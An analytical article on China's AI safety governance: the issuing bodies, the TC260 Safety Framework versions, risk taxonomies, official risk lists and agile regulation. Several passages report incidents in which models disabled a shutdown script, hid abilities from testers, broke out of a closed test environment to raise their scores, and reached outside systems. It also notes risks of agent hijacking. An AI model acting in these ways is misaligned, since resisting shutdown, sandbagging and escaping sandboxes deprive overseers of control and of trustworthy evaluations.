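# China's official and expert positions on international AI safety norms and standards

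## Who speaks for China on AI safety, and with what authority

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and China adopted some of the first binding national rules on AI. Since 2017, China's leaders, ministries, standards committees and scientists have also issued many statements about what makes AI dangerous, how governments should regulate it and who should write the international rules. Most of these statements use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security".

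Chinese statements on AI safety differ greatly in authority. A sentence about keeping AI under human control might come from a rule with penalties, a ministry spokesperson or a professor at a conference, and in English all three can read as "China's position". It helps to know who is speaking and what they have the power to order.

### Party leaders and ministries

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state. Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's small top leadership body, set the direction, and ministries work out the rules. In 2018, for example, Xi said that China must keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the early AI rules himself. State media did not credit him with them, and they lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions.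 A year later, Sheehan told Alex Colville in the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) that the leadership had come to treat AI as a matter of national power and wanted to be more directly involved. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and the official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Such a summary does not bind companies, but officials who draft rules will not knowingly contradict it.

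The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, has written most of the AI rules that companies must obey. According to Sheehan, CAC usually drafts the text, often with experts from institutes under other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds their enforcement powers to CAC's. CAC mainly controls online content, and the early rules reflect that.

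The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry's growth and oversees its conduct. Vice minister Xin Guobin spoke in both roles in August 2026 when he announced nearly 200 key AI standards, along with ethics-review trials in several cities, as Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The State Administration for Market Regulation coordinates much of China's work on international standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

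The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, has recently taken a larger role in speaking for China on AI safety. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told reporters that no single company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and proposed joint work on safety standards and risk warnings (Sina Finance, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026). Wang also promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Such promises deserve some caution because the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced preparations for a draft AI law in June 2023, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that the country still had no unified AI law.

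The Foreign Ministry speaks to other governments. It published the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Neither document imposes duties on Chinese developers. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, warns the public about AI risks through its social media account, but it has signed none of the AI service rules in the table below.

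### Institutes that advise and test

Besides the ministries, there are government-linked institutes that the state runs, funds or supervises. Their staff advise officials and also publish under their own names. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) surveyed these institutes from open sources. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that has evaluated AI systems for outside clients since 2018 and manages the main industry alliance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research centre whose main task is to help the Chinese AI industry, though it has also built several safety tests. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under CAC's guidance on AI safety and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework).

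The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) serves the city of Beijing rather than the nation. Its director is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. At Tsinghua University, Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, heads the Institute for AI International Governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy. Also at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), directs the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences.

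Two other bodies that often come up in foreign-policy debates publish on AI governance but have no power to regulate. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank that foreign scholars widely link to the Ministry of State Security. The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual meeting in Wuzhen, with CAC as its chief sponsor. In 2022 it became an international organisation headquartered in Beijing.

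### What each kind of text can do

Laws, which only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass, have the greatest legal force. State Council regulations rank next, followed by ministry rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". Nearly all of China's binding AI rules are ministry rules. They carry penalties, but a ministry may not create new duties for citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, so CAC's AI rules rely on older statutes about cybersecurity and data.

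Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended. Nobody may sell a product that fails a mandatory national standard. MIIT proposed one for the ethics of humanoid robots on 2 December 2026 (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026), but it is still only a proposal. Recommended standards are voluntary in principle, but companies often cannot ignore them because regulators use them to decide whether a company has met a binding rule. Sheehan told Colville that some recommended standards set out exactly how to test a generative AI system for compliance.

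The Safety Framework ranks lower still, as guidance. When version 3.0 came out in September 2026, the state broadcaster asked Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, how a non-binding document could be useful. He answered that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies (CCTV News, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). This is a scholar's reading, but state television chose to air it, and it fits the way recommended standards work.

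The Central Committee, the larger Party body from which the Politburo comes, issues decisions that have no direct legal force over companies but great political influence on the officials who write the law. State Council "opinions" influence ministries and provinces in a similar way. In its 2025 opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, the State Council told officials to assess the risk to jobs (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, 2026).

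Diplomatic initiatives commit the government politically, though the main consequence of ignoring them is embarrassment. Institute reports have no force. Personal remarks carry the least authority, even when a Party outlet prints them. According to its translator, Cowhig (2026), Professor Zou Zugeng's article *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* appeared in *Guangming Daily*, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals, and again in *Qiushi*, the Party's ideological journal. Editors there evidently found the argument acceptable, but that does not make it policy.

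One announcement can contain statements with different levels of authority. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the list of controlled exports. The list was a proposal, open for comment for a month. But exporters had a binding duty to register covered transfers from the first day, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A spokesperson also gave an official explanation of motive, saying that the controls would help keep AI under human control, as quoted in The Straits Times article *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

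Sheehan argues that the rules change how companies build and release products, even though the Party can disregard them whenever it likes. Some foreign commentators dismiss the rules for that reason. He also concedes that enforcement is selective. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, entrepreneurs told him that CAC was still constantly testing their models and revising each week what content it would accept. He guessed that CAC might enforce visible labelling less strictly, punishing a company if unlabelled disinformation went viral on its platform but ignoring harmless videos. The legal rank of a text is therefore a good guide to what the state can demand, but it is less useful for predicting what the state will demand this year.

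| Date | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Policy plan for government bodies |
| June 2019; September 2021 | Governance Principles; Ethical Norms | Expert committee linked to the science ministry | Non-binding |
| December 2021 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, public security ministry, market regulator | Binding ministry rules |
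| March 2022 | Opinions on ethics in science and technology | Central Committee, State Council | Party and state policy |
| November 2022 | Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | CAC, MIIT, public security ministry | Binding ministry rules |
| July 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | CAC and six other bodies | Binding ministry rules |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic statement |
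| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | Party decision |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Safety Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance |
| March 2025 | Measures on labels for AI-generated content | CAC, MIIT, public security ministry, broadcasting regulator | Binding, with a mandatory standard |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic statement |
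| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | State Council | Policy for government bodies |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Signatory governments | International agreement |
| October 2026 | Draft additions to the export-control list | Commerce and science ministries | Draft; interim registration binding |
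| December 2026 | Proposal for an ethics standard on humanoid robots | MIIT | Proposal, no force yet |

### How an idea becomes a rule

Institute staff matter because their ideas can reach policymakers and shape regulation. The best-documented example concerns food delivery. Around 2017, Party officials grew worried that news apps were letting algorithms decide what people read, and they began work on a rule about recommendation algorithms. The rule did not initially address delivery riders. Meanwhile, academics, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, were studying how dispatch software pushed riders into dangerous schedules. Journalists took up the subject, and in 2020 a long magazine investigation caused a public outcry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was by then preparing its rule. It published a draft in August 2021 and the final text that December.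 The final rule, co-signed by three other agencies, included protections for workers managed by algorithms.

No one has traced as clear a path for warnings about catastrophic risk. Yao has publicly warned that humanity faces elimination if it does nothing about advanced AI, and Xi has written to him praising his scientific work. Sheehan called the evidence that Yao's warnings reach the top circumstantial, which seems right. A scientist's access to leaders means they could have heard his argument, but showing that they accepted it requires an official text.

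### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The experts most worried about catastrophic risk now have a common platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its origins lie partly abroad. In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. China signed the closing declaration. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes there, government bodies that test advanced models. A network of such institutes first met a year later, with ten founding members that did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) left open whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had moved too slowly, but judged that China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

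Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, used dozens of interviews and hundreds of documents to reconstruct how the Chinese institute was formed. Chinese scientists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 grew more receptive to the idea of a national institute, and a month later the Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. A coalition, CnAISDA, won the role and debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the official Chinese delegation there, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* (2025).

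The network has eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body. Beijing-AISI is not a member, although Zeng Yi helped build the network. The network uses Tsinghua's postal address and telephone number.

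CnAISDA differs greatly from the British institute, which started as a new government organisation with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Both the British institute and its American counterpart test models from companies in their own countries. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, and the same three researchers reported no change that October in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Several of its member institutes test models, but under their own names. The researchers think that forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among rivals and let China join foreign discussions without placing new constraints on its developers. CnAISDA's structure is consistent with that explanation, though no official has given it as the reason.

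It is also unclear how far CnAISDA speaks for the state. Fu Ying has said that it began with government support, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that support. The network claims to represent China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. It still made that claim in July 2026, when it gathered more than 70 people in Shanghai for a closed workshop on testing frontier models. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the technical work presented there came from teams at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign institute that talks to CnAISDA reaches well-connected people, but none with the authority to commit a ministry.

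### Safety, security and anquan

The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first. The Chinese word used for "safety", *anquan*, also appears in the terms for national security and cybersecurity. Britain signalled a shift of emphasis in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but *anquan* can be used in the Chinese translation of both names.

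China's generative AI rules require many providers to carry out an *anquan* assessment. Singer and colleagues found that the assessments under the 2023 rules dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. Translating this as "safety assessment" can mislead English readers, who may picture a test for whether an AI system could help with biological weapons or escape control. "Security assessment" would be closer, provided the reader knows that *anquan* includes the security of the political order.

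Sheehan argued in 2024 that Party texts on AI had mostly used *anquan* to mean ideological and political stability, but that a newer use was closer to the Western idea of AI safety. His main evidence was the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which placed AI safety supervision in a passage on public safety, near subjects such as large industrial accidents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the decision did not specify which risks it covered, and the official explanation of it mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. However, in *People's Daily*, a senior official in Jiangsu province cited the decision's line on AI safety as a reason to study the controllability of general-purpose models. When a Chinese text does not define *anquan*, the hazards listed beside it are usually the best clue to its meaning.

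## What Chinese documents count as an AI safety risk

TC260's Safety Framework is the closest thing China has to an official catalogue of AI hazards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body and describes version 2.0 of the framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risk. TC260 has since replaced that version with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which lists hazards ranging from badly labelled training data to models that refuse to shut down.

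TC260 sorts these hazards by source. Inherent risks are weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use AI, and include both accidental and deliberate misuse. Secondary risks are the effects of AI on social structure, culture, ethics and the environment. TC260 also classes the possibility that AI escapes human control as a secondary risk.

### Inherent, application and secondary risks

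Many of the inherent risks are familiar to engineers. Models hallucinate, producing false or invented statements. Deep-learning systems are opaque, so developers struggle to find what caused a fault or who is responsible for it. Attackers can poison training data. If developers train new models on unchecked output from older ones, errors can accumulate and make the new models worse.

TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model writes its safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly check them. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and the maker cannot fix every copy in circulation. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open models, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* noted, so the second criticism applies to much of China's own industry.

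Some of the technical risks that TC260 lists are also political. In its entry on training data, TC260 warns that false or biased material can disturb a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce "illegal information". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. But the information that Chinese law prohibits includes political content, so a model aligned in TC260's sense must also respect the state's limits on speech.

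In the application class, TC260 first lists risks from agents. Someone might steal an agent's credentials, redirect it to a different goal or corrupt its stored memory. Next are risks from "embodied intelligence", which means robots and other machines that AI controls. A surgical robot might injure a patient because its model misread the scene, a lonely person might come to depend on a companion robot, and a fault in one vehicle might spread through a whole fleet. TC260 then lists cyberattacks. People with little skill can now order a complex attack in plain language, and an agent might attack other systems on its own initiative to complete a legitimate task.

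The most familiar secondary risk is the effect on jobs. In a commentary on version 3.0, the South Korean news site OhmyNews also mentioned damage to cultural diversity, a growing gap between those who have advanced AI and those who lack it, and the strain AI places on China's carbon targets. All of these fit TC260's description of secondary risks, because they are slow, society-wide effects that no single developer causes or could fix alone.

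### How the list has grown

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to put the Governance Initiative into practice. According to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), it concentrated on inherent and application risks. However, version 1.0 already included ethics, which a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, lists as one of four areas of application, alongside the network, the real world and cognition.

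In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 gave more attention to secondary effects, such as those on employment, and set out basic principles for trustworthy AI. It also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on CAC's website, China Daily (2025) reported. He described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, described new technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life and principles for grading risks in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

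TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity publicity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, so staff of the regulator helped write the guidance.

The largest change was to give agents and embodied AI separate entries. Wen told CCTV that digital systems used to reflect events in the physical world, but an agent's actions online can now cause them. TC260 also added short accounts of reported incidents, including cases in which models disabled a shutdown script or hid their abilities from testers. In the introduction, it warned that AI already shows signs of improving itself and asked whether the speed and direction of that process might escape human foresight and control. The Framework has become broader with each version, but also more specific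 about advanced AI.

### Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale

In Appendix 1 of version 3.0, TC260 also sets out principles for grading these hazards by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Regulators and companies then match their precautions to the grade. For example, a model has the same inherent flaws whether a shop uses it to write advertisements or a city uses it to run its water supply, but an error in the water supply could harm far more people, so the city's system should receive a higher grade.

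OhmyNews reported that version 3.0 has five grades, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry. TC260 is developing the same idea in a separate draft standard. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the draft's date as 15 July 2026. *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (China Briefing) lists its five levels as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An assessor considers the likelihood and severity of a harm, and the strictest applicable level decides the overall result, so an application that was harmless in most respects but posed a major danger to physical safety would presumably count as major. The draft's appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics.

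This scheme suits products better than research. A powerful model that its developer is still testing has no customers and may have no application scenario, so it would look harmless on two of the three dimensions. Yet some incidents that TC260 describes, such as models breaking out of a closed environment to improve their test scores, happened during testing. The grade for such a model would have to rest almost entirely on its level of intelligence, which is the hardest of the three dimensions to measure.

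### Ideology and export controls

OhmyNews compared version 3.0 with the risks being discussed in the United States Congress, where proposals included audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. It found several Chinese entries with no American equivalent, including illegal information that threatens ideological security (the protection of the Party's official ideas from challenge), cognitive warfare (the use of information to change what a population believes) and information cocoons (personalised feeds that show users only what they already like).

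The last two closely resemble concerns in Western debates about foreign influence and filter bubbles. Ideological security is different because it protects a set of political beliefs, which a true statement can threaten as easily as a false one. Proof that a text is accurate can therefore settle a worry about disinformation, but not one about ideological security.

In item 2.1.4(c), which is stranger still, TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, putting supplies of chips, software, tools and services at risk. It names no country, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The item appears among the inherent risks, under computing facilities, next to backdoors in software components. Version 1.0 also covered supply chains, according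 to Asia Growth Partners.

The entry is defensible because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, and cybersecurity specialists have long treated a system's availability as part of its security. A hospital that relies on AI may be unable to keep its systems running if it cannot replace its chips. But TC260 also complains of barriers to development, which is an economic grievance, and a chip shortage does not make existing models more dangerous. It might even delay the powerful models that TC260 worries about elsewhere in the document. It is also unclear why a foreign government's decision should count as a flaw inherent in the technology.

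Chinese statements can present foreign export controls as a danger, but officials do not apply that argument to China's own controls. The Commerce Ministry, as noted earlier, defended its draft restrictions as a way to keep AI under human control.

### State Security Minister Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published his own list in September 2026 in the government magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信). The Hong Kong news site HK01 summarised it in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. His six risks, in order, are:

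1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, including the software that runs China's critical infrastructure.
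3. **Leaks of secrets.** Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and the data leaves the country.
4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use trade blacklists, technical controls, control of standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** AI develops faster than laws and ethical rules, so regulators struggle to restrain it.
6. **Warfare.** AI has gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and Chen gave the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example.

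Chen and TC260 name many of the same risks, including cyberattacks, political content and export controls. But the dangers on Chen's list come mostly from people, often foreigners. None of the six risks in HK01's summary involves a model acting against its operators' wishes, and the summary does not mention hallucination or biased algorithms. Chen's remedies begin with the Party's overall leadership and also include better monitoring, early warnings and regular security guidelines.

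This is largely because his ministry is an intelligence service, which looks for adversaries, so he naturally describes AI as something they use. CAC regulates companies and describes the risks differently. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five challenges. The first was technical flaws that are difficult to remove. The second included frontier models that had bypassed safety boundaries during tests and gained access to real systems outside. The third was agents, and the fourth was misuse. The last was "technological hegemony", with export controls as the main example. She also complained that some countries publish misleading test reports to discredit Chinese models.

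Chen and Wang spoke within the same month, and both lists are official in some sense. Chen's list alone would suggest that Beijing fears foreign enemies with AI, while Wang's would suggest that it fears unreliable and uncontrollable AI. Wang's is probably the better guide to what developers will have to do, given CAC's role in writing the binding rules.

### Three cases

For comparison, the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as summarized by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. The table applies both schemes to the same three cases.

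| Case | Safety Framework 3.0 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model resists shutdown | Inherent risk, item 2.1.1(d); secondary risk if people lose control of AI altogether | Malfunction |
| Someone fabricates a video of a political leader | Application risk | Malicious use |
| A government bans chip exports | Inherent risk, item 2.1.4(c) | No clear place |

The two schemes nearly agree on the first case. Both treat a model that resists shutdown as a technical failure, and engineers from either country would look for the fault in the model and its training. TC260 puts a single model that doesn't follow instructions in its first class and a general escape from human control in its third. This split has some logic, since a company can fix a single model but might be unable to fix a general escape, but a reader who checks only one class will underestimate how extensively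 TC260 covers the subject.

The international and Chinese labels for the fabricated video are closer than the reasons behind them. Under the international scheme, the video is a risk because someone has used AI to deceive or harm other people. A Chinese regulator would object to that too, but would also ask whether the content itself was illegal and whether it threatened political security. An obvious cartoon of a leader that fools nobody would be difficult to call malicious use in the international sense, but it could still be a violation in China. Chen puts political fabrications first among the risks.

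The chip ban does not clearly fit any category in the international scheme. It involves no misuse or malfunction of an AI system. It is arguably a systemic risk, because unequal access to chips affects how the benefits of AI spread around the world. Even then, the cause would be a trade policy, which the people who imposed it might defend as a safety measure.

### The case against so broad a notion

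A list this long could be criticized for obscuring the worst dangers. Version 3.0 lists badly labelled datasets and models that deceive their testers as separate items in the same format, about a page apart.

Length alone is a weak basis for this complaint. The international report also covers systemic effects, and TC260 devotes one of its five principles largely to loss of control and calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently, according to Outlook India. OhmyNews drew the contrast too sharply when it said that Americans fear technology will escape humanity, while China fears it will escape the order of state and society. TC260 has written down many fears of the first kind.

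What regulators test is better evidence of their priorities. As noted earlier, assessments under the 2023 rules concentrated on political content. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped to draft version 3.0, said that China urgently needed regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. TC260 has already listed these technical hazards in its documents, but by Wang's account testing has not caught up. This supports the critics but does not prove that the breadth of *anquan* is to blame, since it is also much easier to ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject than to find a backdoor in its code.

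The charge of political control is partly right. Sheehan and Singer observed that concern about newer risks has grown alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The double meaning of *anquan* lets an official present censorship as a safety requirement, although the Safety Framework did not create China's censorship of AI. A company with a small *anquan* team will probably have it work on politically embarrassing answers before hidden flaws, because those answers are likely to bring penalties sooner.

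Chinese officials' standard reply is that a country must pursue development and security (发展和安全) together. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September 2026 that Beijing put equal emphasis on the two, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). CAICT wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that industry can grow soundly only with a "safety core" built into the "flywheel" of development.

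The argument behind the slogan gives a reason for counting so many things as security risks. Unsafe technology holds back development, as Wang Lihong implied when she said that unreliable and opaque systems were keeping AI out of demanding settings. Weak development also makes a country insecure, because it must then depend on foreign chips and models that others can withhold. On this view, chip bans and job losses are both security risks, since either could leave the state weaker or society less stable.

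The equal-emphasis formula helps much less when the two aims conflict. If a laboratory has built a model that might be dangerous and a competitor is about to release a similar one, the formula does not settle whether the laboratory should wait. TC260's wording leans towards development, since it calls innovation and development the "first priority" straight after the phrase about equal weight. The formula also does not rank hazards against one another, so the critics' complaint about dilution remains. Only the grading scheme might answer that complaint, provided that assessors can give a dangerous model a high grade before anyone uses it.

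## The concern that policy lags behind technology

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked four questions at the opening session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how humans should get along with machines when machines begin to think, how anyone can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening. He then made four proposals on innovation, safety, culture and global governance.

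Xi's question about governance adds his authority to a worry that Chinese officials and scholars had already voiced. The Chinese text, which CCTV broadcast, uses the verb *genshang* (跟上), to keep pace or catch up, which implies that governance is behind or soon could be. The state-run English news site ECNS instead had Xi asking how to tackle ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which omits the worry and offers a remedy. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told CCTV that everyone who studies AI governance needs to attend to the four questions. TC260 wrote in the preface to Safety Framework 3.0 that it was looking for the correct answers to them.

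### What lags behind what

Most people who raise this concern mean that law lags behind what AI can do. Global Times reported that Wang Wei, chief operating officer of the social media company Weibo, told a Beijing seminar two days before Xi's speech that capabilities had evolved "far faster than expected". *From Static to Agile* (Lü, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls traditional regulation "increasingly inadequate" for a technology so complex and changeable. Chen Yixin's list of six risks includes the same concern.

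Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks the problem is more basic than slow lawmaking. The rules for cyberspace assume that regulators can identify who acted and hold that person responsible. But when an AI agent acts across borders and no human directs the key step, responsibility is spread across the model, the data, the computing power and the platform. If Cai is right, passing AI laws faster would not close the gap, because the laws would still assume an identifiable person behind each act.

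Testing can also lag behind law, because a ministry can order companies to release only safe models long before anyone knows how to check that a model is safe. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that AI was making safety testing harder and that defences were still at an exploratory stage.

Xi's question about the divide touches on differences between countries. At the Beijing seminar, Zeng Yi said that countries had prepared unevenly for AI risks, with rich ones showing "significantly higher readiness", in Global Times' paraphrase.

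It matters which of these gaps a speaker means, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Faster lawmaking might help law catch up with capability, but every new legal duty adds to what testers must check. A new rule in Beijing also does little for a regulator in Ethiopia who has no staff to test models.

Governments could also close the gap by slowing the technology down. In September 2026 journalists asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about warnings from the American AI industry, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that progress "should be slower". Guo agreed that AI was developing "at an incredible speed" but did not call for slower development. PTI reported that he concluded governments should calibrate regulation and strengthen safeguards promptly.

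### The argument for agile governance

The usual Chinese answer to this concern is "agile governance", which means regulating through guidance, pilots and frequent revision instead of one fixed law. TC260 made it a principle of Safety Framework 3.0, which describes officials who track the technology, respond quickly and "run alongside" it (随行伴跑). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, told CCTV News that this approach keeps the framework developing in step with AI.

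Chinese officials and scholars tend to make the case for it in pieces. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI capabilities change faster than a legislature can pass or amend a statute.
2. A law written too early may regulate the wrong thing.
3. Officials can revise guidance and pilots quickly, and learn from them.
4. So guidance, pilots and yearly revision should come first, and statutes should follow once officials know what works.

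The history of the Safety Framework supports the claim about speed. TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) called it a "significant upgrade". The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that by the end of that year, large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 had to rewrite its treatment of agents within a year, a pace Wen described as running in small, quick steps. A detailed statute from the autumn of 2025 would have needed amending almost at once.

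But this compares AI with statutes, the state's slowest way of making rules. Chinese ministries can write binding rules quickly. CAC, for instance, finalized its rule on recommendation algorithms about four months after the draft. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Zeng Yi and others, lists later CAC measures on generative AI, content labels and chatbots that imitate people. The speed of AI is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to make the rules voluntary.

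The best Chinese evidence for the claim that early law misfires comes from self-driving cars and finance. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes how regulators in both fields began with local experiments and moved towards national standards. Those fields are unusually well suited to experiments. A city can confine test cars to certain roads, and crashes are easy to notice. A general-purpose model cannot be confined in this way once people have downloaded it. The paper also found that the AI regulations of Shanghai and other provinces mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry, so there has been too little local experimentation with AI rules to support the argument.

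Xu, in *Experimentalist Governance*, argues that China should treat AI regulation as a series of experiments whose results accumulate. This would require officials to do more than revise the rules often. Someone would also have to record what each safeguard achieved, because a committee could add new hazards to its list every year without finding out whether the previous year's precautions had worked.

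Learning by trial and error also rests on the usually unstated premise that mistakes will be small enough to correct. That is probably true when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. TC260 partly allows for this by telling officials to act promptly against threats to human survival, national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. The World Internet Conference paper goes further. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls on developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down.

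### How a regulatory sandbox works

The main tool for pilots is the regulatory sandbox, which gives a company some legal leeway to run a trial for a limited period and on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. TC260 uses the same Chinese word, *shaxiang* (沙箱), for the isolated computing environment in which engineers test a model. Officials mean the computing kind when they warn about AI escaping a sandbox.

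Safety Framework 3.0 calls for sandboxes that are flexible, dynamic and controllable. According to OhmyNews, the framework includes entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a participant can avoid liability. For example, a company that wanted an agent to book hospital appointments and transfer patients' records would first have to show that it met the entry criteria for health care. It might then run the agent under supervision in two hospitals for six months. If the agent sent some records to the wrong clinic, the company would report and fix the fault, and might avoid a penalty if it had kept to the conditions. The regulator could then use what it learned to write rules for every hospital.

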